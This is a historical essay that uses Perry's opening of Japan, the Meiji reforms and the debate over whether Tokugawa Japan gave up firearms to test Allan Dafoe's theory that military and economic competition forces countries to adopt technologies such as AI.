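# Perry's Black Ships, Meiji Japan and Whether a Country Can Refuse AI

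## What happened when Perry's ships came to Japan?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), among them Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, now cite the forced opening of Japan in 1853–54 in arguing about whether a country can refuse a powerful technology. Japan had by then been at peace for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1867. The shogun governed from Edo, today's Tokyo. Under him, some 250 lords, or daimyo, ran their own domains, each with its own finances and soldiers. The emperor lived in Kyoto and had great prestige but almost no power. An American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry broke the shogunate's limits on foreign contact. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and in 1905 the government that replaced it defeated Russia.

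### What the seclusion policy closed and what it left open

Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate shut out the Spanish and Portuguese, whose missionaries it feared would prepare the way for an invasion, and forbade Japanese to travel abroad. These rules formed the core of the seclusion policy, often called *sakoku* or "closed country". Matsukata's *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* reports a definition that follows the shogunate's own officials: no Japanese could leave, only Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom (modern Okinawa) had official relations with Japan, and only the Chinese and the Dutch could come to trade.

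The Chinese and Dutch traded at Nagasaki, in the south-west. The domain of Tsushima handled relations with Korea. Satsuma, a large southern domain, had invaded Ryukyu in 1609 and traded indirectly with China through the islands. Matsumae, in the far north, dealt with the Ainu, the indigenous people of what is now Hokkaido.

"Closed" is therefore a poor description of Japan, and the historian Henry Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls isolation the most pernicious of the five myths. Foreign trade rose somewhat after the edicts, then shrank after 1715 because the shogunate wanted to keep precious metal at home for coinage. In 1721 the shogun Yoshimune lifted the ban on Chinese translations of Western books, provided they did not discuss Christianity, and by the end of the century Japanese scholars were reading Dutch originals. They studied mostly medicine at first, but around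 1800 their interest widened to other fields, including military science.

Japanese scholars could read about steam engines, but Japan had no ship that could stop a steamship. The shogunate had done away with large warships in 1609, and in 1853 the lord Ii Naosuke wrote that the coast had had no cannon-armed vessel fit to oppose an invader since.

### What Edo knew before 1853

The shogunate allowed the Dutch to trade on condition that the head of their post at Nagasaki supply a yearly report on events abroad. From 1840 the Dutch added special reports on the Opium War, in which Britain defeated China and forced it to open ports. Later special reports included rumours of Perry's expedition, according to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013). Rüegg's *Naval Technology and the Geopolitics of the Kuroshio Highway* (2025) explains that the Chinese defeat particularly alarmed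 Edo because a hostile fleet could cut off the city's supplies. The British had sent five steamboats and eleven sailing ships up the Yangzi and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried southern grain north. Edo also depended on shipping, with cargo arriving on about 7,500 vessels a year.

The shogunate first responded by softening its policy toward foreign ships. Its standing order since 1825 had been to fire on them, and in 1837 its gunners had driven off the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship bringing home seven Japanese castaways. In 1842 it revoked the order and let officials give passing ships food and water. Two years later the Dutch king wrote to urge Japan to open itself before it suffered China's fate, but the shogunate declined. In 1846 an American commodore, James Biddle, brought two warships with over a hundred guns to Edo Bay and left without an agreement.

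Perry surprised few people in high office. Rüegg counts four naval incursions on the capital between 1837 and Perry's arrival, and the shogun's senior council heard on 26 May 1853 that his squadron was heading for Edo, more than a month before it got there.

Japan had also begun to prepare, though unevenly. Abe Masahiro, the chief councillor from 1845, strengthened the defences of the bay. The domain of Saga, which guarded Nagasaki, built a reverberatory furnace from a Dutch manual in 1850 to cast iron cannon, and Satsuma soon began one of its own. But money was short and opinion was divided. The shogunal archivist Shibukawa Rokuzo wanted to perfect the old harbour defences rather than copy foreign methods. He argued that copying was a waste because foreigners changed their methods every year and would have moved on by the time Japan caught up, and events in the 1860s partly bore him out.

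### Perry's two visits

Perry anchored off Uraga, at the mouth of Edo Bay, on 8 July 1853. He had four ships, two steam frigates and two sailing sloops, with 65 guns and a little under 1,000 men (Dower 2008, *Black Ships & Samurai*). He refused to go to Nagasaki, threatened force against the guard boats around his ships and had his men take soundings in forbidden waters. On 14 July he landed 400 sailors and marines and delivered a letter from President Millard Fillmore (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Chronology of Service*). He left within days and promised to come back in the spring.

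In the letter, included in *Meiji Japan through Contemporary Sources*, Fillmore asked for friendship and trade, kind treatment for shipwrecked Americans, and a southern port where steamers could buy coal, food and water. If the Japanese doubted the wisdom of trade, he wrote, they could try it for five or ten years and then restore the old laws. Protecting American whalers was a respectable reason for asking, but coal was probably a more important one, because Congress had been planning steam routes across the Pacific since 1848 and steamers needed a great deal of it. The *Mississippi*, Perry's oldest steamer, burned 2,336 pounds an hour.

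Perry demanded access to Japan but did not demand that it industrialise, and the eventual treaty did not require the Japanese to build factories, railways or a modern army. The gifts he brought in 1854 included a miniature steam locomotive and a telegraph, but these were only meant to advertise American technology.

Historians still disagree about whether Perry threatened Japan in writing. He is said to have handed over white flags with a note saying that America would win any war and that the Japanese should raise the flags when they wanted the fighting to stop. The text survives in Japanese, in a volume of official records published in 1910. When a school textbook presented it as fact in 2001, three Japanese historians protested in a statement reproduced in History News Network's *The Japanese Textbook that Gets American History Wrong*. They wrote that Perry reported delivering three communications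 of his own, that this note was not one of them, and that the American archives hold no others. They added that the 1910 editors had marked the document as doubtful.

Miwa (2015), in *Perry's "White Flags" Revisited*, takes the same editorial mark for a guarantee of authenticity, but he also reports the later view that the threat was oral. Yabuki (2017), in *S. Wells Williams' Contribution to the Opening of Japan*, defends the note and suggests it was a memorandum for Perry's interpreter, Samuel Wells Williams. He names four historians who reject it. One of them, Mitani Hiroshi, objected that nobody on board could write Japanese of that quality. The case against the note looks stronger. White flags of some kind do seem to have been present, since a Japanese lord complained about one within weeks, though he took it as a signal that the Americans wanted peace.

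The answer matters little, because Perry wrote in an undisputed letter of 7 July that he had brought only four of his smaller ships and would return, if necessary, with "a much larger force".

On 5 August Abe took the unusual step of circulating translations of the American letters to officials and lords. He asked for their frank opinions and promised not to punish anyone for unwelcome ones. Tokugawa Nariaki, lord of Mito, wanted war. He gave ten reasons against making peace, including the Opium War, and trusted in spears and swords if the foreigners came ashore. But he admitted that the lords' weapons had hardly improved since 1842, and in the same memorandum he asked the shogunate to order steamships, shipwrights and the newest guns from the Dutch. Ii Naosuke, lord of Hikone, wanted to trade for a time, use merchant ships to train a navy, and restrict trade again once Japan was strong.

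The two men became bitter enemies. They disagreed about timing and honour, but they agreed that Japan needed Western warships. A few years earlier, Shibukawa had defended the idea of meeting the foreigners with the weapons Japan already had. That idea had lost its most powerful advocates before Perry came back.

He returned in February 1854. His force grew over the following weeks to nine ships, three of them steamers, with more than 100 guns and around 1,800 men. On 31 March the shogunate's commissioners concluded the Treaty of Kanagawa. Under its terms, printed in full in DocsTeach's *Treaty of Kanagawa*:

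- American ships could take on wood, water, coal and provisions at Shimoda at once and at Hakodate a year later, but only through Japanese officials.
- Japan would help shipwrecked Americans and leave them at liberty.
- An American consul could live at Shimoda after eighteen months.
- Any privilege that Japan later granted to another country would pass automatically to the United States.

A commercial treaty was missing. Perry had won his coaling stations and protection for the whalers, and trade had to wait.

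### From the treaties to civil war

The first American consul, Townsend Harris, obtained a trade treaty in 1858 without a fleet of his own. He was helped by events in China, where Britain and France were fighting another war against the Chinese. Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius, the head of the Dutch post, had explained to officials at Nagasaki how Britain had turned a small incident into that war. Dejima Tokyo's *Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius* treats those talks as more important than the help Donker Curtius gave Harris directly.

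The new treaty (extracts in the University of Texas' *The Treaty of Amity and Commerce Between the United States and Japan*) was to open Kanagawa and Nagasaki to American residents and trade in July 1859, and Niigata and Hyogo later. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France also obtained similar treaties in 1858. Historians call them the unequal treaties because Japan lost the right to set its own tariffs and foreigners accused of crimes were tried by their own consuls.

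Ii, by then the shogunate's chief minister, approved the American treaty without the emperor's consent. In March 1860 samurai, nearly all from Nariaki's Mito, killed him outside Edo castle. Trade added to the anger. Gold was worth about five times its weight in silver in Japan but about fifteen times on the world market, so foreign merchants bought up gold coins with silver and shipped them out, and food and silk prices rose. Radical samurai rallied behind the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians".

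Two domains tested that slogan. In September 1862 retainers of Satsuma killed a British merchant, Charles Richardson, who had got in the way of their lord's procession. Britain demanded compensation, and in August 1863 seven British warships shelled Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, and burned much of the town. Satsuma's gunners killed the flagship's captain. Choshu, at the western end of the main island, took the emperor's order to expel foreigners literally and began firing on Western ships in the strait of Shimonoseki in June 1863. American and French warships retaliated that summer. In September 1864 a combined fleet of seventeen British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed the batteries and carried off the guns.

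Satsuma and Choshu remained hostile to the shogunate, but they stopped trying to expel foreigners by force and began buying Western weapons. Satsuma paid its compensation, made friends with the British and secretly sent students to London. In 1865 it bought some 7,000 rifles at Nagasaki in its own name and passed them to Choshu, which the shogunate had barred from the arms market. The two old rivals formed an alliance the next year.

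By then the shogunate had been rearming for a decade, to a standard that would not hold still. Hoya, in *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*, describes its plan of 1855 to make 10,000 muskets, of which contractors had produced 8,000 by 1861. These were smoothbores. The rifled Minié gun was meanwhile spreading through Western armies, and in a British comparison that Hoya reproduces, twenty men firing ten rounds each at a large target scored as follows:

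| Distance (yards) | Smoothbore percussion musket | Minié rifle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 42.5% | 80% |
| 300 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 52.5% |

Shibukawa had been right that a copyist would always be behind, but wrong that the old methods were the safer choice. When the shogunate attacked Choshu in 1866, a samurai from another domain watched Choshu's men run forward in groups, scatter behind cover and load new guns from the breech. He saw no spears among them. The shogunate's campaign failed. Japanese workshops could not make breech-loaders, so the winners depended on foreign dealers. Hoya's list of Satsuma's purchases at Nagasaki in 1867–68 comes to almost 6,600 guns.

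The last shogun gave up his powers in November 1867. In January 1868 Satsuma, Choshu and their allies declared a government in the name of the young emperor Meiji, and beat the shogunate's supporters in a civil war that ended in June 1869. During the war the new government told the domains to send riflemen and gunners and leave other fighters at home. These events make up the Meiji Restoration. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that new weapons and army reform helped speed the shogunate's fall.

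Hein, in *Placing Modern Japanese History in the Twenty-First Century*, considers foreign pressure and domestic discontent too entangled to separate as causes of these events, and notes that most historians no longer try to. Well before Perry arrived in 1853, poor samurai resented rich ones and distinctions of inherited rank were blurring. The foreign ships gave discontented people a cause to fight for, and they got rifles from foreign dealers.

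### The Meiji reforms and their price

The men who took power had learned at Kagoshima and Shimonoseki that a single domain could not hold off Western warships, and they began by centralizing the state. In 1869 the lords handed their land registers to the emperor, and in August 1871 the government replaced the domains with prefectures under appointed governors and took over the taxes. That December about a hundred officials and students left for America and Europe, led by the court noble Iwakura Tomomi. They failed to renegotiate the treaties, but they spent more than a year and a half touring shipyards, parliaments, schools and arsenals, and most of the leaders came home convinced that industry had to come before foreign war.

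The ministers who stayed in Tokyo began reforms without waiting for the others to return. In 1872 they decreed compulsory elementary schooling and opened the first railway, 29 kilometres from Tokyo to Yokohama, with British engineers and money borrowed in London. In 1873 they introduced conscription for men of every class and replaced the old rice taxes with a money tax of 3 per cent of land value, which gave the treasury a steady income. They also inherited more from the shogunate than they liked to admit, including the Yokosuka shipyard, which French engineers had begun in 1865. By 1880 the army's arsenal was producing a rifle of Japanese design.

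The reforms took decades to produce results. About 28 per cent of school-age children were enrolled in 1873, and more than 90 per cent by 1905. The railway network exceeded 6,000 kilometres by 1900. Exports rose from about 15 million yen in 1868 to about 200 million in 1900, partly because prices rose, and in 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported for the first time. Japan also had advantages that predated the reforms. Hein lists high literacy, good internal transport and deposits of coal, which the steamship powers wanted to buy.

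War was the hardest test of Japan's modernisation. In 1894–95 Japan fought China over Korea, beat a fleet that included two German-built battleships larger than any ship Japan owned, and took Taiwan and an indemnity worth more than twice the Japanese government's yearly revenue before the war. Much of the money went into the navy. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904 it had six modern battleships, all built in British yards, and at Tsushima in May 1905 its fleet sank or captured all eight Russian battleships present. The victory showed that Japan could train, finance and organise a modern navy, though its own heavy industry was still catching up. The treaties of 1858 also took decades to undo. Foreigners lost their separate courts in 1899, and Japan recovered full control of its tariffs only in 1911.

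Many Japanese suffered greatly from these changes. Farmers rioted against conscription and the new taxes. The samurai lost their monopoly on arms, and then in 1876 their stipends and the right to wear swords. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, a Satsuma commander who had helped to win the civil war, led a rebellion of former samurai in the south. The conscript army crushed it in eight months, and more than 12,000 people died on the two sides.

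Japan's neighbours suffered more. The Japanese government took over the Ainu lands as Hokkaido in 1869 and abolished the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879. In 1876, after sending warships to the Korean coast much as Perry had come to Edo, it imposed an unequal treaty of its own on Korea. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

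## How does Dafoe get from Japan to a general rule?

Dafoe first used the example of Japan in an academic debate about technology in general, in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. He discussed the same ideas more loosely in a February 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

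The quarrel was about who or what decides which technologies a society ends up with. Technological determinism is a family of views that stress how technology follows its own course of development and shapes society. One of the milder versions holds that large systems gather momentum, so that a city built around the car is hard to rebuild for walking. Bolder writers, such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, described technology almost as a force that carries people along. A later generation of sociologists and historians, the social constructivists, answered that people's choices, interests and ideas decide which technologies are built and how they are used. They studied single inventions closely and showed, for instance, that early bicycle makers had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be. Dafoe told Wiblin that when he began his doctorate at Cornell, his department regarded determinism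 as a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

Dafoe's solution is to consider the scale at which scholars look. Those who study a workshop or a committee mostly find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as faster transport, taller buildings and greater energy use. Farming also spread across the world, even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

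Dafoe explains the point with an analogy to the moon. Suppose some scientists explain the movement of water by the wind and others by the rocks people throw in. A third group notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss this merely because nobody yet knows how the moon could pull on water, but the third group still has to supply a mechanism. The analogy makes determinism look a little stronger than it is, since tides are easy to check and far more regular than any trend in history. But determinism does need a mechanism, as the analogy implies, and Dafoe proposes competition.

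### Three conditions

Lynn White, a historian of medieval technology, wrote in 1962 that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to enter. Dafoe accepts this as far as it goes. His reply in the interview is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He calls the theory military–economic adaptationism, and in 2015 he gave it three conditions:

1. Groups compete intensely, and go on doing so for a long time.
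2. New technology makes new social, economic or military arrangements possible.
3. Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them an advantage in the competition.

If all three hold, societies will over time come to resemble whatever wins wars and markets, even if no one intends it. Only one group has to adopt the advantageous arrangement. Its rivals can then copy it, or they can refuse and gradually lose land, trade and people to the groups that adopted it. Either way, more of the world ends up living under the new arrangement.

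This claim is about a whole population of societies, and it does not predict what any one of them will do or how long one that refuses will last. People remain free to choose between designs that work equally well, so a constructivist can be right about bicycles while a determinist is right about artillery. Dafoe treats both views as special cases of a wider theory of selection. In his thesis he pictured selection in layers, with psychology and culture at the bottom, military and economic competition above them, and the natural environment at the top. He put the environment at the top because a society could beat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lived on.

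Wars are rare, and most governments that build railways or power stations have no enemy at the border. Dafoe argues that the threat of war can still shape their choices through vicarious selection, which means adapting to a threat one foresees before it does any damage. He takes the idea from the history of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they can find bad designs without crashing aeroplanes. A government can likewise study a neighbour's defeat and reform before it is defeated itself.

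His other example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until war made the cost of the arrangement too high. Dafoe names the Second World War in the interview, but the article correctly gives the First. Parliament set up a board to build a national grid in 1926, and the grid was working before the second war began. The example supports him only in part. It shows a political preference giving way to cost, but Britain faced no threat of invasion over its electricity, and the preference had survived for decades.

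Vicarious selection makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. One can always say that a country reformed because it had been defeated or because it saw a defeat coming. Dafoe admits this difficulty and grants that one could equally attribute the reforms to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. He therefore looked for a society that had gone against the demands of competition, so that the pressure to change would clearly come from outside.

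### What Japan is meant to prove

According to Dafoe, Tokugawa Japan chose its own course on firearms and foreign contact while it faced hardly any competition. When competition returned with Perry in 1853, Japan could only "adapt or be dominated", in the words of the 2015 article. He told Wiblin that few cases are this clear, because most societies absorb outside pressure gradually and often imitate richer or stronger ones for status.

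Wiblin added that Japan could do this only because it was an island. On the steppes of Asia, he said, it would have lived in fear of invasion and could never have fallen so far behind. Dafoe agreed, and the point makes his first condition more precise. Japan was free to do without new technology only as long as the sea was hard to cross in force. Steam, which Japan had done without, removed that protection by making the crossing easier. By 1853, MIT Visualizing Cultures notes, a steamer could reach Japan from California in only eighteen days.

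The case is less clean than Dafoe suggests. Before Perry arrived, the Opium War had alarmed Edo, and Saga had begun to cast cannon. That is vicarious selection, which fits the theory but makes Japan a weaker experiment, since some Japanese were already responding to foreign pressure. It is also imprecise to say that "Japan" chose, because the shogunate made the rules and a merchant who wanted to sail abroad had no say in them. Dafoe concedes in passing that power played a part in the decision.

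Dafoe is careless with details in the interview, but his mistakes don't weaken the argument. He describes metal ships moving upwind without sails, but half of Perry's first squadron had no engines. The steamers had wooden hulls, and ibiblio's *Ships of the American Squadron* describes them as paddle-wheelers that also carried sails. Dafoe says Perry promised to return in a year, but the *Perry Narrative* puts his squadron back in Edo Bay on 13 February 1854, after seven months. Two steamers were enough to make the threat, and the shorter delay increased the pressure.

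Dafoe says that Perry demonstrated how his cannon could bombard the shore. The flagship did fire a ceremonial thirteen guns as Perry went to deliver the president's letter, but the squadron never shelled the coast. The government in Edo gave way because it foresaw defeat, so even Dafoe's central example depends partly on anticipation. Dafoe's claim that Japan had lost the technology of firearms matters far more to the argument, because if that claim is wrong, there was much less of a refusal for Perry to reverse.

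### Four other countries under pressure

One country's experience cannot show what usually happens. In 2015 Dafoe supported the Japanese case by saying that Japan's neighbours were colonised, which would make them examples of what happens to countries that don't adapt. Ethiopia also belongs in the comparison, though it was not a neighbour, because it is the best-known case of successful resistance.

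| State | What it adopted, and when | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Qing China | Arsenals and shipyards from the 1860s, German battleships in the 1880s, very few railways before 1895 | Defeat by Japan in 1895, loss of ports and territory, fall of the dynasty in 1912, but no colonial conquest of the whole country |
| Korea | Almost nothing before 1876, a small modern army unit from 1881, wider reforms from 1894 | Japanese protectorate in 1905, annexation in 1910 |
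| Siam (now Thailand) | A trade treaty with Britain in 1855, then modern ministries, railways and conscription between 1892 and 1905 | Loss of outlying lands to France and Britain, independence for the rest |
| Ethiopia | Imported rifles and artillery, mostly from the 1870s to the 1890s, and almost no industry | Victory over Italy in 1896, Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941 |

Dafoe's statement is about half right. It fits Korea, and Vietnam, which France took in stages between 1862 and 1884, but not China or Siam. It also leaves out that Japan colonised Korea, which suits his theory rather well because Japan had itself adapted under pressure before it put pressure on Korea.

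China is an awkward case for Dafoe's rule. Its officials began building arsenals soon after British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860, several years before the Meiji government existed. But they reformed the state much less than Japan did. Regional officials controlled separate fleets, and most of the southern ships stayed out of the war with Japan. In 1877 the authorities bought the country's first commercial railway, a short line near Shanghai, and tore it up. Dafoe could reply that China adapted too little. That may be so, but he would then need to measure adaptation without looking at who won, because otherwise "adapt or be dominated" is true by definition.

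Korea came closest to refusing outright, and for a while it succeeded. A French expedition withdrew in 1866. In 1871 American marines and sailors captured several forts but left without the treaty they had come for. Neither France nor the United States cared enough about Korea to send a larger force. Japan cared more, and it got a treaty in 1876. How long a weak state can refuse seems to depend heavily on how much a strong one wants something from it.

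Siam gave way early and reformed steadily, but it still lost territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its lands east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of the country alone, as a buffer between their empires. Reform made Siam easier to deal with and harder to take over on a pretext. But Siam could not have beaten either empire, and it probably owed its independence at least as much to their rivalry as to its reforms. Dafoe's formula does not account for a country that survives because two stronger ones want a buffer between them.

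Ethiopia adopted the guns but almost nothing else. The emperor Menelik II bought rifles wherever he could, including from Italy. At Adwa in March 1896, his army of perhaps 100,000, most of them with firearms, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Ethiopia had no railway at the time and almost no arms industry. In 1935 Italy attacked again, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. A determinist can say that Ethiopia eventually lost because it hadn't adopted the rest, but that defeat came forty years later, which is a long time for a government deciding what it must adopt.

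All four countries ended up replacing their old arsenals with foreign weapons, as Japan did, which supports Dafoe. But the pressure to build factories, railways and a new kind of state was weaker and slower than the pressure to buy weapons, and a country's fate also depended on its terrain and on quarrels between stronger powers.

### Two centuries of data

Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, looked for the same pressure in statistics. In *Technological Change and the International System*, they followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They wanted to know why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

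Their explanation starts with a government that faces lobbies for and against a new technology and also wants to survive disputes with other states. If one side in a dispute is much stronger, the other backs down, and a little more technology changes nothing. If the sides are close in strength, a small edge can decide the outcome. This implies that governments will support new technology more when disputes are more likely and when states are more evenly matched.

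To measure this, Milner and Solstad used an index of how concentrated power is in the world. It combines each state's share of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If π is a state's average share and n the number of states, the index for a given year is:

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The measure equals 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when a single state has everything. A low value stands for strong competition, and years with low values did have more wars and military disputes.

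The main analysis used 82,567 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year. Use of a technology per head grew by an average of 4.26 per cent a year, but by 5.6 per cent, nearly a third faster, when the index was one standard deviation below its mean. This effect was larger than that of war or of a similar change in a country's level of democracy. It grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy. Changes in the index also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

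These results support Dafoe's general idea, with some reservations. The index has only one value per year, so the 82,567 observations contain just 188 separate readings of competition and make the result look more certain than it is. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across the world for each of those years, the relationship held, but it shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy. The index also includes steel and energy use, which are themselves signs of technology, so the argument could be circular. This problem seems minor, because leaving them out made the effect slightly stronger.

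The size of the effect matters more for Dafoe's argument. By the same estimate, adoption would still grow by about 2.9 per cent a year even if power were one standard deviation more concentrated than average. Competition speeds up adoption that would happen without it, presumably because people want telephones and tractors anyway. Milner and Solstad also say they do not explain why one country adopts a technology and another does not, which is the question in Japan's case.

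They do describe one country, Sweden, in detail. Its parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways, and one of the opponents' arguments was that trains might spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, three months after Perry anchored off Uraga. Nobody was attacking Sweden, but its politicians saw that the European peace was ending, and they soon voted for large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railways were taking almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Sweden is a better example of vicarious selection than Britain's power stations, because the timing and the speeches both suggest that the foreign threat prompted the investment.

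### Just-so stories and milder competition

Dafoe himself warned in 2015 against "just so stories", in which a scholar takes whatever exists and invents an advantage to explain it. Japan is less open to this charge than most examples, because people at the time saw the advantage of steamships and rifles and wrote about it before they acted. But Dafoe looked for a case that fit his rule, so Japan cannot show how often the rule holds. It does show that the mechanism exists, which is enough to rebut the view that a society can always choose freely. To show that societies can rarely refuse a technology, he would have to look at every state that tried and count how many succeeded. The four countries above are a small start, and their record is mixed.

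The 2015 article also sets limits on the theory, which is weaker where military competition is mild. Wiblin argued in the interview that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but added that warnings about falling behind an adversary still carry weight in the politics of almost any country. That is true, but such warnings put less pressure on a country than Perry's fleet put on Japan, because voters can reject them. Economic competition continues in peacetime, but a country that loses at it usually becomes poorer and survives.

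The other limit is that rules and norms can govern competition. Tokugawa Japan is an example, though Dafoe does not use it. The lords kept their own soldiers for more than two centuries without an arms race, because the shogunate restricted their castles and made their families live in Edo as hostages. In 1862 the shogunate let the families go home, and within four years Satsuma and Choshu were arming against it.

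## Did Tokugawa Japan really give up the gun?

People who disagree about whether a country can refuse a technology often rely on the same story, in which Japan mastered firearms in the sixteenth century, put them aside in the seventeenth and took them up again after Perry came. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his short 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. He used it to argue that a society can refuse a powerful weapon, while Dafoe uses it to argue that such a refusal lasts only until a stronger rival arrives. Historians of Japan mostly think the story is wrong, and its errors matter to both arguments.

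### Perrin's story and its readers

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought the matchlock, a gun fired by a burning cord, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was then divided among warring lords. Morillo argues in *Guns and Government* (1995) that their domains were in practice independent states, fighting for survival much as European states did. Guns spread quickly, and within fifty years gunners made up about 30 per cent of the army Japan sent to Korea.

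According to Perrin, the samurai came to hate a weapon that let a hastily trained farmer kill a master swordsman. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, therefore brought gun-making under his control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, while paying the smiths whether they worked or not. A text in the Nippon Foundation's library lists Perrin's reasons for the change: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, they despised a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce, and foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade. The last reason deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a country that nobody is about to attack risks little by neglecting its guns.

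Perrin, who had fought in the Korean War, offered Japan's example as encouragement to people trying to control nuclear weapons. Some readers took it that way. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review, paired the book with a volume on the dangers of nuclear war. It quoted both Perrin's warning that Japan was "no exact analogy" and his belief that progress is something we can "guide, and direct, and even stop". Others were doubtful from the start. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but questioned whether an oddity from a long peace in a closed, feudal country proved anything about technology in general.

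The story later entered the American debate over gun control. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, found that campaigners for stricter laws used it, as did David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate who argued that only a dictatorship could have disarmed the Japanese. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern law to the occupation after 1945, when the Allies ordered house searches and the police collected some 780,000 rifles and hunting guns within months.

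In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says Japan "sort of uninvented the firearms". He says the shogunate brought everyone who could make guns to one place and paid them "a stipend to not build firearms", until the Japanese had "lost the technology". His lesson is the opposite of Perrin's, but it depends on much the same facts.

### The guns in the villages

Accounts of Japan's disarmament often begin with the sword hunt of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the second article of his order mentioned only swords and short swords, and other orders let villagers keep guns for killing animals. Enomoto, summarising the work of Japanese historians, concludes that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to stop farmers from wearing swords, a mark of the warrior class. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García,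 2026) reports a surviving list of weapons confiscated in Kaga province that fits this reading. Officials there took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and the list mentions no guns.

Under the Tokugawa, villagers went on owning guns, often in large numbers. Enomoto gives these local counts:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, main districts | 1634 | 1,630 | |
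| Kumamoto, main districts | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | more than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba, mountain villages | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba, mountain villages | 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu | 1863 | 158 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogunate in 1633 |

These are scattered places, and some were hunting country. The Matsumoto figure probably comes from the same survey as Galindo García's breakdown of 1,040 guns in that domain, which shows that officials confiscated 500 of them. They licensed the rest, more than half, to villagers: 439 for scaring animals off the crops, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence.

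After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, the last big uprising before the nineteenth century, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his lands. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. This is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account, since a government trying to rid the country of firearms would hardly have allowed it.

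The authorities did try to control what guns were used for. David Howell, one of the few historians outside Japan to have challenged Perrin in detail, showed that for most of the period people regarded village guns as farm implements. A farmer typically borrowed one from his lord for a season or a year, with a wooden tag as his licence, and the village was responsible for it. Enomoto tells of a man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it to a neighbour because the village thought him selfish. But in 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill every member of a village that took up bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water.

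Lords and villagers also seem to have had an unwritten understanding not to shoot at each other. Protesting villagers sometimes brought guns but fired them as signals. Lords held back partly because the shogunate punished those who fired first, and partly because a lord who shot his own farmers lost his standing with the other farmers.

### The guns in the castles

The samurai did not give up guns either. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject between 1608 and 1621, and shooting became a respectable martial art alongside archery and swordsmanship. Ieyasu was known as a fine shot. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

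The warrior class displayed guns in public, which it would not have done if it thought them shameful. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how lords and shoguns paraded guns on journeys, at weddings and at funerals. In the 1820s a Dutch resident saw the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many matchlocks, their cords already lit, that he wondered whether he was watching a military exercise.

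Galindo García estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation. This rough estimate is based on the size of the samurai population, so it may leave out many of the villagers' guns, and most of the guns it does include were left over from the civil wars. Even so, it shows that Tokugawa Japan still had firearms.

Japanese smiths also kept making guns. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese government text for tourists, those at Kunitomo and Sakai supplied the shogunate throughout the Tokugawa period. The lord of Sendai, in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and set up his own gun works, which ran until the nineteenth century. Gunnery teachers, whose trade had supposedly disappeared, made the shogunate's new muskets under contract after 1855.

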